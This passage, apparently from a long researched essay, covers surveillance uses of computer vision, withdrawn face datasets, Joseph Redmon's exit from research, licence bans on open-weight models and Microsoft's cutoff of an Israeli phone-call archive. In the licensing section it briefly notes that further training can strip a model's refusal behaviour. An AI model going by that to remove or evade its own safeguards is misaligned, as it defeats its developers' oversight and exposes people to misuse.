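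Much of the fivefold rise also comes from growth in patenting. In the preprint's data, patents cited 664 papers from the 1990s and 2,327 from the 2010s. If the surveillance share had stayed at one half, the number of linked papers would still have risen three and a half times. The rest of the increase comes from the rise in that share, which may partly reflect changes in how people write patents.

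The 90 percent figure comes from a sample of 2010s papers that patents had already cited, so it reflects what inventors found useful, not computer vision as a whole. "Data about humans" is also a broad category. One paper in the sample counted because it split scenes into objects and used a picture of an office as its example.

The paper's broad scope rests on its definition of surveillance as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to a person. A car that brakes for pedestrians would qualify. Luca Soldaini, a co-author, told 404 Media that police have asked for footage from self-driving cars. That is a fair point, but the footage is useful to police because the company stores it, and a car could detect a pedestrian, brake and discard the picture.

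The preprint's team looked for papers and patents that guaranteed all data would stay under the control of the person it described, and found none among the 200 documents. A research paper would often have no reason to discuss storage, but the patents described products, and none included anything like the Apple–Google design.

However, an applicant may patent something and never build it, or may list uses only to widen the patent's coverage. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) says cautiously that most of the patents "can be used in surveillance technologies". Conversely, a police supplier can use a published method without filing a patent. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower count, limited to work such as face recognition that could be used to watch individuals or groups. It noted that people often use even these algorithms for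 harmless things, such as tagging friends in photographs.

The study shows that computer-vision researchers often focus on people and that inventors of surveillance systems draw on their publications. It can't show how much surveillance exists because of that research.

Surveillance also probably did not depart from the field's founding purpose. Kalluri and colleagues write that computer vision emerged in military settings, where it was used to identify targets and gather intelligence, among other things. An engineer who patents a border-surveillance system may therefore be pursuing one of the field's original aims. The idea that a good purpose failed to constrain later users fits particular people and projects much better than it fits the whole field.

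### Photographs for research only

When vision researchers did restrict how their work could be used, they usually restricted the use of their data. A face-recognition program learns from a very large number of labelled photographs. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, released in 2016, held about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, collected from the web without their individual consent. Its licence allowed only "non-commercial research" and prohibited users from passing on the collection or anything derived from it. DukeMTMC contained video recorded on Duke University's campus for testing software that follows several people across several cameras. Its licence banned commercial use.

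The creators withdrew both datasets in 2019, after an investigation in which Harvey and Laplace criticised how the images had been gathered and what others were doing with them. Microsoft told reporters that "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised unofficially for breaking the rules on research with human subjects. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that researchers often withdraw data without explaining why or telling people to stop using it.

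Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined 946 papers that cited these two datasets, a third called Labeled Faces in the Wild, or their derivatives. In their sample of about one in five papers citing the withdrawn datasets, those published in 2020, the first full year after the withdrawals, used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. That suggests roughly 270 and 365 uses across all such papers that year. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers could not find every derivative.

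One reason was that copies remained available. MS-Celeb-1M could still be downloaded in 2021 from Academic Torrents and Archive.org. The original DukeMTMC had gone, but two derived datasets still contained its images. One of these, DukeMTMC-ReID, contains cropped images of individual people and is used to test whether software can recognise the same person in another camera's footage. Its makers seem to have produced it automatically from the original annotations, and researchers used it much more than the original dataset. Across all three datasets, Peng and colleagues counted 41 derivatives, of which 21 enabled a new application. Seven added labels, including gender, race or ethnicity, and "attractiveness".

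A model trained on the photographs keeps what it has learned after the photographs are gone, and other developers can build it into their products. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories on GitHub, the code-sharing site, that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Only three carried over the non-commercial term, and the other 18 had licences that permitted commercial use.

It was unclear whether this broke the rules, because the licence did not mention trained models. In online discussions that the three researchers collected, a representative of PyTorch, a widely used software library, called commercial use of such models "a subjective matter of comfort". Another commenter wrote that nearly everyone assumes data licences do not cover the models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". The researchers warn that this evidence is anecdotal. Still, a company that used the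 photographs to train a face recogniser for sale would plainly have broken the terms, and a company that downloaded an already trained one got much the same benefit.

The licences had other weaknesses. DukeMTMC's footage was used to teach software to follow people, but its ban on commercial use did not cover police forces or armies. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found that the licences of the withdrawn datasets it examined did not address the reasons for withdrawal, such as privacy. When Microsoft emptied the MS-Celeb-1M website, it also removed the licence, so anyone who later found a copy of the photographs could no longer look up the official terms.

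Labeled Faces in the Wild is an example of a restraint that came too late. Its creators released the collection of face photographs in 2007, without a licence, to test research programs. In 2010 the best program matched faces correctly only 84.5 percent of the time on the easiest version of the test, so few companies had a product to advertise. By 2021 the best score was 99.9 percent. Only 3 of the 38 results listed on the dataset's website before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019 the site added a disclaimer that nobody should use the test to judge a commercial product, but it had no legal force, and companies went on advertising their scores.

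### Seven years after the withdrawal

Researchers still use the withdrawn photographs. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports that most of the best-known face datasets are no longer available from their original sources, but that people often redistribute them online. Two leading vision conferences now caution authors against using retracted data.

*FunFace* (2026), which presents a method for training face-recognition software, reports results on data derived from MS-Celeb-1M. It acknowledges that the dataset was withdrawn and cites fair comparison with earlier work as the reason for using the data. The need for comparison is probably a large part of why the data is still used. A new method has to beat older ones on the same data, so each paper that uses a dataset gives the next team a reason to use it too.

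The terms still have some force. *How Private is Private?*, an October 2026 comparison of ways to disguise faces, uses another derivative of MS-Celeb-1M. It lists the data as research-only and acknowledges that the data's collectors did not ask for consent. Its accompanying benchmark contains no pictures, and users must accept research-only terms. Academics may well respect such terms even when nothing else enforces them, because they publish under their own names and expect reviewers to check. Companies that sell face recognisers, however, need not say what data they trained them on.

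Peng and colleagues recommended that creators manage a dataset for as long as people use it. Creators could approve risky requests case by case, state whether the terms cover trained models, and require permission for new derivatives. Conference committees could require authors to name their datasets and certify that they had followed the terms. These steps would close several of the gaps above, but the researchers acknowledge that the steps depend on willing participants. Dataset creators told the researchers that they already get little credit and would have even less reason to share data if they had to manage it for years.

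Some newer datasets have more precise terms. *A View From Somewhere* (2023) describes a collection of face images and human judgements about them, released by Sony AI. The dataset's documentation prohibits using it to develop or improve face recognition. The people who supplied the judgements can withdraw their consent, after which Sony stops hosting old versions that contain their information. But the accompanying Creative Commons licence forbids only commercial use and does not mention face recognition, so the ban on face recognition is closer to a request, at least for non-commercial users such as universities.

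### Joseph Redmon stops

In 2016 Joseph Redmon, a graduate student at the University of Washington, presented a program called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). It finds and labels the objects in an image in a single pass, fast enough for live video. Many developers adopted it because it was fast, open source and well documented, according to Import AI (2020), a newsletter about AI research. Redmon placed no restriction on YOLO that could have kept soldiers or police from using it.

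Redmon's public doubts grew over about two years. In *Computers can see. Now what?*, a talk in Mumbai, Redmon (2018) questioned the ethics of research that had attracted military interest for drone warfare, though the same technology could help with cancer screening and self-driving cars. In November 2019 he appeared on Raw Data's *Training Computers to See* (2019), a podcast episode that covered, among other things, applications of his work that he had never envisioned and that might be used to kill. He had also remarked, somewhat sarcastically, that the military helped fund vision research.

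On 20 February 2020, Joseph Redmon, the creator of YOLO, announced on Twitter that he had given up computer-vision research "because I saw the impact my work was having" (quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*). He said he had loved the work but could no longer ignore its military applications and the threat to privacy. His tweet was part of an argument about NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which had just told authors to discuss the broader impact of their papers, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). Some colleagues sympathised, while others thought he was the kind of researcher who ought to carry on.

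Within months of Redmon's departure, Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao released a fourth version of YOLO, and by June Import AI described a program with several owners and "brand name wars". Anyone already using YOLO to watch people lost only the improvements Redmon would have made, and other developers supplied their own. Redmon could not take back what he had published, just as Arthur Galston could not take back his soybean findings.

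The preprint of the *Nature* study helps explain why Redmon's departure made so little difference. At 74 percent of the institutions it covered, most of the papers that patents cited were used in at least one surveillance patent. Even allowing for the crude word list, this suggests that the work is spread across the field, so many people could replace anyone who leaves. In Trinity College Dublin's announcement of the study, Birhane recommends conscientious objection, collective protest and cancelling surveillance projects. If many researchers refused at once, they would be harder to replace, but Redmon acted alone. His example may have led some students to choose other subjects, though nobody seems to have measured that.

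Leaving did change Redmon's own work, and he has since returned to computer vision for a purpose he chose. His website describes him as a research scientist at Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, where he works on AI for environmental and humanitarian groups. In 2026 he spoke at a workshop on AI for peace about his thinking since he left. He is also a main contributor to OlmoEarth, a family of models that interpret satellite images. Herzog, Bastani and colleagues (2025) write in *OlmoEarth* that they built the models for non-profit organisations, and partners already use them for mangrove conservation and food security.

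Ai2's *OlmoEarth* (2025) comes with published models, code and training data, and some of the uses it lists involve monitoring. One is vessel detection for maritime safety and fisheries enforcement, and a model that finds fishing boats can find other ships as well. But each pixel in the training images covers ten metres of ground, so the models cannot pick out a person. The team tried images with 2.5-metre pixels and dropped them because the results were not significantly better, not to protect anyone. The coarse images still rule out the use that troubled Redmon most about privacy, and a downstream user would have to find sharper images and retrain the model to remove that limit.

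## Licences for downloadable AI models

The licence on Microsoft's face photographs did not mention the models that people trained on them. In 2022, AI developers began attaching conditions to the models themselves. These conditions matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own computers. A company that runs a model on its own machines can close the account of someone who misuses it, but it cannot cut off people who run downloaded copies. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this by training the model further, which leaves the licence as the main restraint.

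### The bans and the duty to pass them on

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed that developers complement legislation by writing their own view of proper use into licences that courts could enforce. These behavioural-use licences let anyone use a model or code for any purpose except those listed as harmful. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL).

BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under a RAIL licence in 2022. Among other things, the licence bans users from harassing people, spreading falsehoods to harm someone, giving medical advice or predicting whether a person will commit a crime. Meta's policy for its Llama 2 model bans military use and espionage. It also bans collecting or inferring sensitive personal information, such as health details, without legally required consent.

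These licences are also meant to bind people who get the model second-hand. Anyone who shares BLOOM, or a model derived from it, must include the same bans in their own terms. Meta requires people who redistribute Llama to include a copy of its licence.

Developers can also assemble their own licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where they can add any of fifteen optional bans to ten compulsory ones. People made 308 licences with it in 14 months. They seldom added the bans on warfare or on causing death and injury, possibly because few could imagine a text generator being used for either.

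Open-source organisations reject all lists of banned uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not allow a licence to restrict use in any field of endeavour. The free-software movement likewise begins with the freedom to run a program for any purpose. On this view a ban on warfare has the same fault as a ban on competitors, because the author controls what other people do with their copy. Users also have to read each list and guess how its author would interpret it.

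Some developers have switched between licence types. The image generator Stable Diffusion first came with behavioural-use terms, then with an open-source licence, then with behavioural-use terms again. The Chinese company DeepSeek put such terms on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

Other developers combine a permissive licence with a separate list of banned uses. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, give the example of Alibaba's Qwen models, most of which are released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy that bans certain uses, but neither the licence nor the models' download pages mention it. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and sets out all the conditions for passing the work on, so nothing in it makes a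 separate list of bans binding. Someone who relied on the licence could reasonably ignore the policy.

### Is there anything to license?

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, who teaches law at Stanford, argue that even a carefully written list of bans may have little legal force under American law.

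An ordinary software licence relies on copyright, which lets an author stop others from copying a work. The licence permits copying on certain conditions, and a user who breaks one loses that permission, so further copying infringes the copyright. An American appeals court accepted this reasoning for an open-source licence in 2008. The author can enforce the copyright against anyone who copies the work, including people who never agreed to the licence.

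A copyright licence for a model works only if copyright protects the model's weights, and Henderson and Lemley think it probably does not. Copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. American law also excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation from copyright, and weights look much like a procedure for turning an input into an output.

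Copyright does protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that nobody reads. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. A company could instead claim that the weights are a protected compilation of its training data. But it would then have to argue that the model contains that data, which authors suing AI companies allege and the companies deny. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can easily switch to other software.

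No court has settled whether model weights can be copyrighted. Henderson and Lemley concede that developers have some control over how a model turns out, since researchers have trained models to express particular political views, and a judge might find enough human authorship in that. Much of the rest of their argument depends on the answer, because developers could enforce a copyright in the weights against people who are not bound by a contract.

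Without copyright, the creator must rely on contract law, which requires an agreement. American courts usually enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, but they are sceptical of terms that are only linked. People who download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official pages now have to click to accept the terms, but people who download a copy from somewhere else often do not.

Even a valid contract may be unenforceable, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about how broadly this rule applies. In 1996 one appeals court held that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, so a company could enforce a ban on commercial use of its database. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius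 did not own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court thought the site was using its terms to control copying.

This doctrine threatens some terms more than others. Llama 2's licence forbade people to use the model's output to improve a rival language model, and Henderson and Lemley think courts are least likely to enforce such terms. Bans on harmful uses have a better chance of being enforced. A rule against impersonating someone, for example, protects privacy and has little to do with copying.

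A creator that overcomes all these obstacles still has to show a loss. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the injured party, and a company that gave its model away cannot point to a lost sale. It might claim harm to its reputation, but that is hard to value in money. An injunction, a court order to stop, would be more useful, but only against someone the contract binds.

### One model in four hands

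Suppose a company releases a language model on terms like Llama 2's. A developer clicks to accept them, trains the model further and uploads the altered version to a hosting site under the MIT licence, without the original terms. A data firm downloads this version and builds a tool that infers people's health and religion from their online posts. A landlord pays to use the tool over the internet to screen tenants, without the consents that local law requires. The company that released the original model learns of all this.

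| Who | Agreed to the terms? | Creator's claim if weights have copyright | Creator's claim if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, by clicking | Infringement and breach of contract | Breach of contract, with little loss to prove |
| Hosting site | No | Can demand removal of the copy | Can ask for removal under the site's own rules |
| Data firm | No, it saw only the MIT licence | Infringement, even if it believed it had permission | Probably none |
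| Landlord | No | Probably none, since it copied nothing | None |

Without copyright protection, the creator's best claim is against the developer, who dropped the licence terms but did no surveillance. The creator probably has no claim against the firm that built the surveillance tool, and certainly has none against the landlord. The creator might argue that the firm induced the developer to break the contract, but the firm could reply that copyright law overrides this claim too.

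The tenants are not parties to the licence, so they have no claim under it, though they may have one under a privacy statute. The licence depends on the same statute, because Llama 2's clause bans collecting personal data only when it is done without the consents that "applicable laws" require. In a country with no such law, or one whose law exempts the police, the same surveillance might not breach that clause.

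The landlord also has no practical way to learn about the ban. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) argues that when a cloud company serves an open-weight model to its customers, the legal obligations still apply in theory, but the customers can no longer see them.

### How often the terms survive

Behavioural-use licences spread quickly at first. In September 2022, about 0.5 percent of the models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, used OpenRAIL, the version of the RAIL behavioural-use licence that allows commercial use, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). By January 2024, RAIL licences covered 24.0 percent of the models that had any licence, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024). McDuff and colleagues put the share at 12.1 percent in 2025, although the number of models with such terms had roughly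 doubled, from about 42,000 to 79,000, because the site had grown so fast. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified the licences differently and reported a share of 19.0 percent in April 2025.

Popular models are not much more likely to carry bans. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found that 21.2 percent referred to an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4 percent had permissive open-source licences. The first figure leaves out Qwen models, which made up 19.2 percent of the sample, because their download pages do not mention their acceptable-use policy.

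The terms often disappear when someone alters a model and uploads the result, as in the example. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, traced how licences changed between a model and those derived from it. The changes were mostly from Llama, Gemma (Google's open-weight family) and OpenRAIL terms to permissive licences, or to copyleft ones, which require people to share modified versions on the same terms. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because people who modify a restricted model have no right to loosen its terms.

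Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub for programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They analysed the structure of the code to find commands that load or run a model, which excluded programs that only mentioned one in a comment. They found 136,375 projects using 6,999 of the models, then compared each model's licence with the licences in the projects that used it.

By one study's rules, 35.5 percent of the links between a model and a project broke the model's licence. Most of these breaches paired a model under AI-specific terms with a project under a permissive licence. When a model had AI-specific terms, the linked project had a licence of the same kind in 0.4 percent of cases. Copyleft licences, which programmers have known for decades, were kept in 25.3 percent of cases.

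The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. Jewitt and colleagues counted a breach when a project did not carry the model's terms, even if the project's own code could properly have a different licence. But many programs contain no copy of the model and fetch it from Hugging Face when they run. An author who puts an MIT licence on such a program has not necessarily relicensed the model. When the researchers applied a European Commission compatibility table that omits AI-specific terms, only 3.2 percent of the links were in breach.

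The finding that the terms disappear from view is better supported. A programmer who reuses one of these projects will usually see a permissive licence and no mention of banned uses. Carelessness probably explains much of this, since Jewitt and colleagues calculated that choosing a different licence would have fixed 86.4 percent of the conflicts.

None of these studies measures whether people do the things the licences forbid. McDuff and colleagues note that software can scan code for a licence but is much worse at detecting what someone does with the code. They suggest hidden marks that would identify a model or its output, and a public forum for complaints. A mark could show which model produced a text, but the model's creator would still need to see the text and work out why someone wanted it.

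### Who has enforced anything

Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had sued for damages or an injunction over its responsible-use terms, though they thought there had been perfect test cases. Stable Diffusion's terms ban harassment and content meant to harm others, yet people have used it widely to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

In March 2023, Meta tried to control the spread of its first Llama model by sending copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies. It gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. Suppliers of hosted models have found it easier to control how their models are used. OpenAI, for example, did not need to go to court to ban a developer whose bot imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

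Creators may also have reasons not to sue. They collect training data from websites whose owners object, so a ruling that strengthened online terms could be used against them. A defeat would also show that the bans were unenforceable, whereas an untested ban may still deter a cautious company. Henderson and Lemley had seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms.

The terms had not yet been tested in court when McDuff and colleagues wrote in May 2025. A later American lawsuit concerns a limit on use, but it involves two companies that had signed a contract. Fastcase, a legal research company, accused Alexi of breaking a data licence by using Fastcase's data for a generative AI product. Alexi replied that the agreement did not rule this out. Fastcase ended the licence and sued, and in December 2025 Alexi asked the court to restore the earlier arrangement, according to Proskauer's *Data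 License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*. Fastcase knew who its customer was and could withdraw access to the data, whereas the creator of a downloadable model usually does not know who its users are and cannot take the model back.

The hosting site can act faster than a court. In 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face removed two models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping, one of them called "XiJinPing Singing". *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that its staff explained a removal by citing a section of the underlying project's licence. Hugging Face at first redacted its record of the removal request, and after press coverage it said that the rightsholder had made it. A licence can therefore have some effect without a lawsuit, but this use of one did not obviously protect anybody from harm. Removal also does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

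### Statute or private terms

Henderson and Lemley want legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and to ban those uses directly. A statute would bind the data firm and the landlord whether or not they had agreed to any terms. Legislators also answer to voters, while a company writes its terms alone and may prioritize enforcing the ones that protect it from competitors. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, add that users seldom read or understand such terms, even though the terms can take away their legal rights.

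Bans set by developers can also do harm. Llama 3.2's policy forbids people to circumvent its safety measures and makes no exception for researchers testing them in good faith. The ban may deter honest researchers without stopping criminals.

A San Francisco case supports the argument for public law. In August 2024 the city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, which applies whether or not the operators had accepted a licence.

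The best reply is that private terms can cover what a statute cannot. The US Constitution prevents the government from banning much hate speech and disinformation, but a company may forbid people to use its model for either. Henderson and Lemley accept this, and they want courts to enforce some narrow responsible-use terms. Terms may also influence companies with legal departments, which would rather comply than pay for a lawsuit they might win. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* had in any case presented licences as an addition to legislation.

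The reply is persuasive for users who have accepted the terms and have something to lose, but it doesn't help against the data firm in the example, which never saw the terms. Chae and colleagues propose licences written specifically for open-weight models, with the bans built in. That would remove the conflict between Apache 2.0 and a separate policy, but it would not create a contract with someone who never accepted the licence.

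Statutes also have limits, since they apply only within a country's borders and a legislature can exempt its own police and army. Legislators may also restrict the release of models instead of particular uses. In 2026, 77 companies and organisations signed a letter asking the US government to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open-weight models, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. The kind of law Henderson and Lemley favour would leave developers free to publish models.

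California has combined the two approaches. Its AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to put a hidden label in the content their systems make. A provider that licenses its system must contractually require the licensee to keep the labelling function. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

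The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it may apply whether or not the weights are protected by copyright. But the Act depends on the provider finding out, and it is doubtful whether someone who picked up a relabelled copy counts as a licensee. Henderson and Lemley expect the Act to give people very little incentive to comply. The legislature postponed its start from January to August 2026, so officials have had little time to apply it.

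### Military use of Llama

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at People's Liberation Army institutes, had built a military tool called ChatBIT from an early Llama model. They had trained the model further on military dialogues so that it could process intelligence and answer commanders' questions. Their paper, published that June, does not show that the army used ChatBIT in operations, but building the tool was itself hard to reconcile with Meta's ban on military uses.

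Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it could do little more because the researchers already had the weights. To enforce the terms of a free download, Meta would have had to persuade a court with jurisdiction over an institute of the Chinese army. Meta learned of the breach only because the researchers had published their work.

Three days later Meta announced that it was opening Llama to American government agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. This was an exception to Meta's own ban, and Meta later extended the exception to several close allies of the United States. It needed nobody's consent, just as DJI had needed none to switch off its geofencing. A public licence, unlike a negotiated contract with a defence ministry, gives the people who rely on its bans no say when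 the author waives them.

Meta's ban could restrain only organisations that cared about having its permission. These probably included American defence contractors, and Meta gave them permission.

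## Microsoft's cloud and the Israeli military's phone-call archive

A cloud company can stop serving a customer who breaks its terms, whereas Meta could not take back downloaded copies of Llama. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the services it sold to the Israeli military because of an archive of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft acted only after journalists reported what the archive contained, because it had promised its customers not to look at their data.

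### What the journalists reported

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published a joint investigation on 6 August 2025. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian. It reports that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, moved recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

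The unit's own servers had room only for the calls of the tens of thousands of Palestinians it regarded as suspects. Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, wanted to store far more. He had been an intelligence officer in the West Bank during a wave of stabbings in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services, and had concluded that watching known suspects was not enough. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate, specially secured area within Azure. Sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

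The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The journalists converted this to about 200 million hours of audio without counting actual recordings. They could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft.

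Three intelligence sources said the archive had helped plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone, it looked for one in the archive. Several sources insisted that the archive had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. These accounts can all be true, because an archive of nearly everyone's calls can help find an attacker and also supply something to hold against almost anyone.

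Microsoft has confirmed some of the report and denied other parts:

| What the journalists reported | Microsoft's position |
|---|---|
| The military stored data on Azure in the Netherlands | Confirmed, without giving an amount |
| The military used Microsoft's AI services | Confirmed, without saying what for |
| The stored data included recordings of civilians' calls | Not confirmed, because Microsoft did not open the files |
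| Nadella supported the project at the 2021 meeting | Denied: he attended for ten minutes, and the subject was cybersecurity |
| Staff in Israel could tell what the data was | The company said it had not been aware of any surveillance |
| The archive helped to plan airstrikes | No evidence of harm, according to a review three months earlier |

The Israeli army went further and said that Microsoft had never worked with it "on the storage or processing of data". But Microsoft had acknowledged in May that it sold Azure services to the defence ministry. The army may have meant only that Microsoft's staff did not handle the recordings.

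### Two reviews

Microsoft restricts the use of its cloud and AI services through written terms that apply to every customer. The terms forbid using the services to harm others unlawfully, and Microsoft says they also prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military was a paying customer, so Microsoft had a contract to enforce.

Microsoft (2025) reported the results of its first review on 15 May. It had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on clouds that other companies supplied.

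That gap does not explain why the review missed the phone calls, which were on Microsoft's own servers. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, suggests instead that the employees in Israel who knew the most were the least forthcoming with the reviewers. Executives at headquarters later had to consider whether those employees had concealed information from them. If so, interviewing more of those employees would not have helped much.

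On 15 August, nine days after the investigation appeared, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the reviewers had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions.

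Microsoft judged the evidence strong enough to stop the service, but did not publicly conclude that Unit 8200 had carried out mass surveillance. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been permitted, and has not disclosed what the ministry replied. A supplier can act on much weaker proof than a court would require because it does not need to persuade a judge before it closes an account. As a result, a customer may lose a service on evidence that outsiders cannot check.

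### Why Microsoft did not look

A cloud company knows how much storage a customer rents, in which country, and which AI services the customer pays for. It also has its own contracts, invoices and emails. But on a bill, a terabyte of intercepted calls looks much like a terabyte of recorded customer-service calls, and the company would have to examine the files to know which it was storing.

Microsoft did not open the military's files. Smith wrote that respecting customers' privacy meant that "we do not access our customers' content in this type of investigation". The company had chosen this rule itself, so it is only partly true that Microsoft could not see how the military used its cloud. There are good reasons for the rule. Hospitals, banks and newspapers keep confidential files on Azure, and few would stay if Microsoft searched their files whenever someone accused them of something. Governments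 would also press the company to search on their behalf.

Microsoft's promise of customer privacy protected a newspaper's sources, but it also protected an intelligence agency's recordings of people who had made no agreement with Microsoft and whose own privacy the promise did not cover. Microsoft tried to respect the privacy of both its customers and the people recorded by forbidding mass surveillance and using only its own records to investigate it. This meant it had to rely on others to learn what the files contained. Smith thanked the Guardian because, he said, its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not get.

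The privacy rule was not the only reason Microsoft's headquarters did not know what the data was. One internal document described daily contact between Microsoft's engineers and the unit, and some of the engineers had served in it. An intelligence source said that the unit did not formally tell Microsoft's Israeli executives what the data was, but that they knew it was audio and that the unit had run out of space. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. Microsoft could have questioned its staff more closely without opening any of the unit's files.

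Microsoft had a financial reason not to. In 2023 it expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, and the unit's leaders hoped to store ten times as much data.

### Journalists and protesters

Staff had been objecting for months before the investigation. A campaign called No Azure for Apartheid wanted Microsoft to end its contracts with the Israeli military, and in May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual developer conference. In July, 60 investors holding $80 million in shares, a tiny part of the company, asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who misused its AI. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, an article in the Israeli business paper Globes, reported that protesters got into Smith's office in August and that two employees lost their jobs over it. JNS reported that there were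 also protests at one of Microsoft's European data centres.

IHRB concludes that journalism and the subsequent legal review, rather than staff criticism, made Microsoft act. The order of events supports this, since the protests led to a review that cleared the ministry and the August report led to one that did not. The journalists named a unit, a country and a quantity of data, which Microsoft could check against its own records, whereas the protesters had accused it of complicity in general terms.

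Some of the journalists' sources worked at Microsoft, and the documents came from inside the company, so employees who could not persuade their managers may have had more effect by talking to reporters. Protests also made the report harder for Microsoft to ignore, although nobody can say whether the company would have acted without them.

Microsoft has since opened a channel for staff to report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish. This could help the company catch the next case earlier, but not if the staff who know about a project are content with it, as some in Israel seem to have been.

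### Where the data went

Unit 8200 had about seven weeks between the investigation's publication and the cut-off. Soon after publication, it moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data centre, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Neither Amazon nor the army commented.

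According to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, Israeli officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data and that the army had lost no operational capability. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss, and Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the unit had lost AI tools for analysing very large amounts of data and would need time to move to another supplier.

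Evidence from a criminal case suggests that the backups were incomplete. The United States is prosecuting Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk*, published in October 2026, reports on court filings about 50 recordings of calls from that day. Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, gave six of them to the FBI. A Shin Bet representative told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop the authentication of the six copies, and no ruling has been reported.

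If the filing is accurate, the cut-off had a real effect, including on something few people would want to stop. Microsoft could disable a subscription, but unless it looked at the stored calls, it could not separate a recording that might convict a killer from millions of calls between people who were not suspected of anything.

After the cut-off, Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with software, cloud services, AI services such as translation, and help with cybersecurity. Amnesty International welcomed the cut-off but wanted Microsoft to examine all of its contracts with Israel.

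### Microsoft Israel after the cut-off

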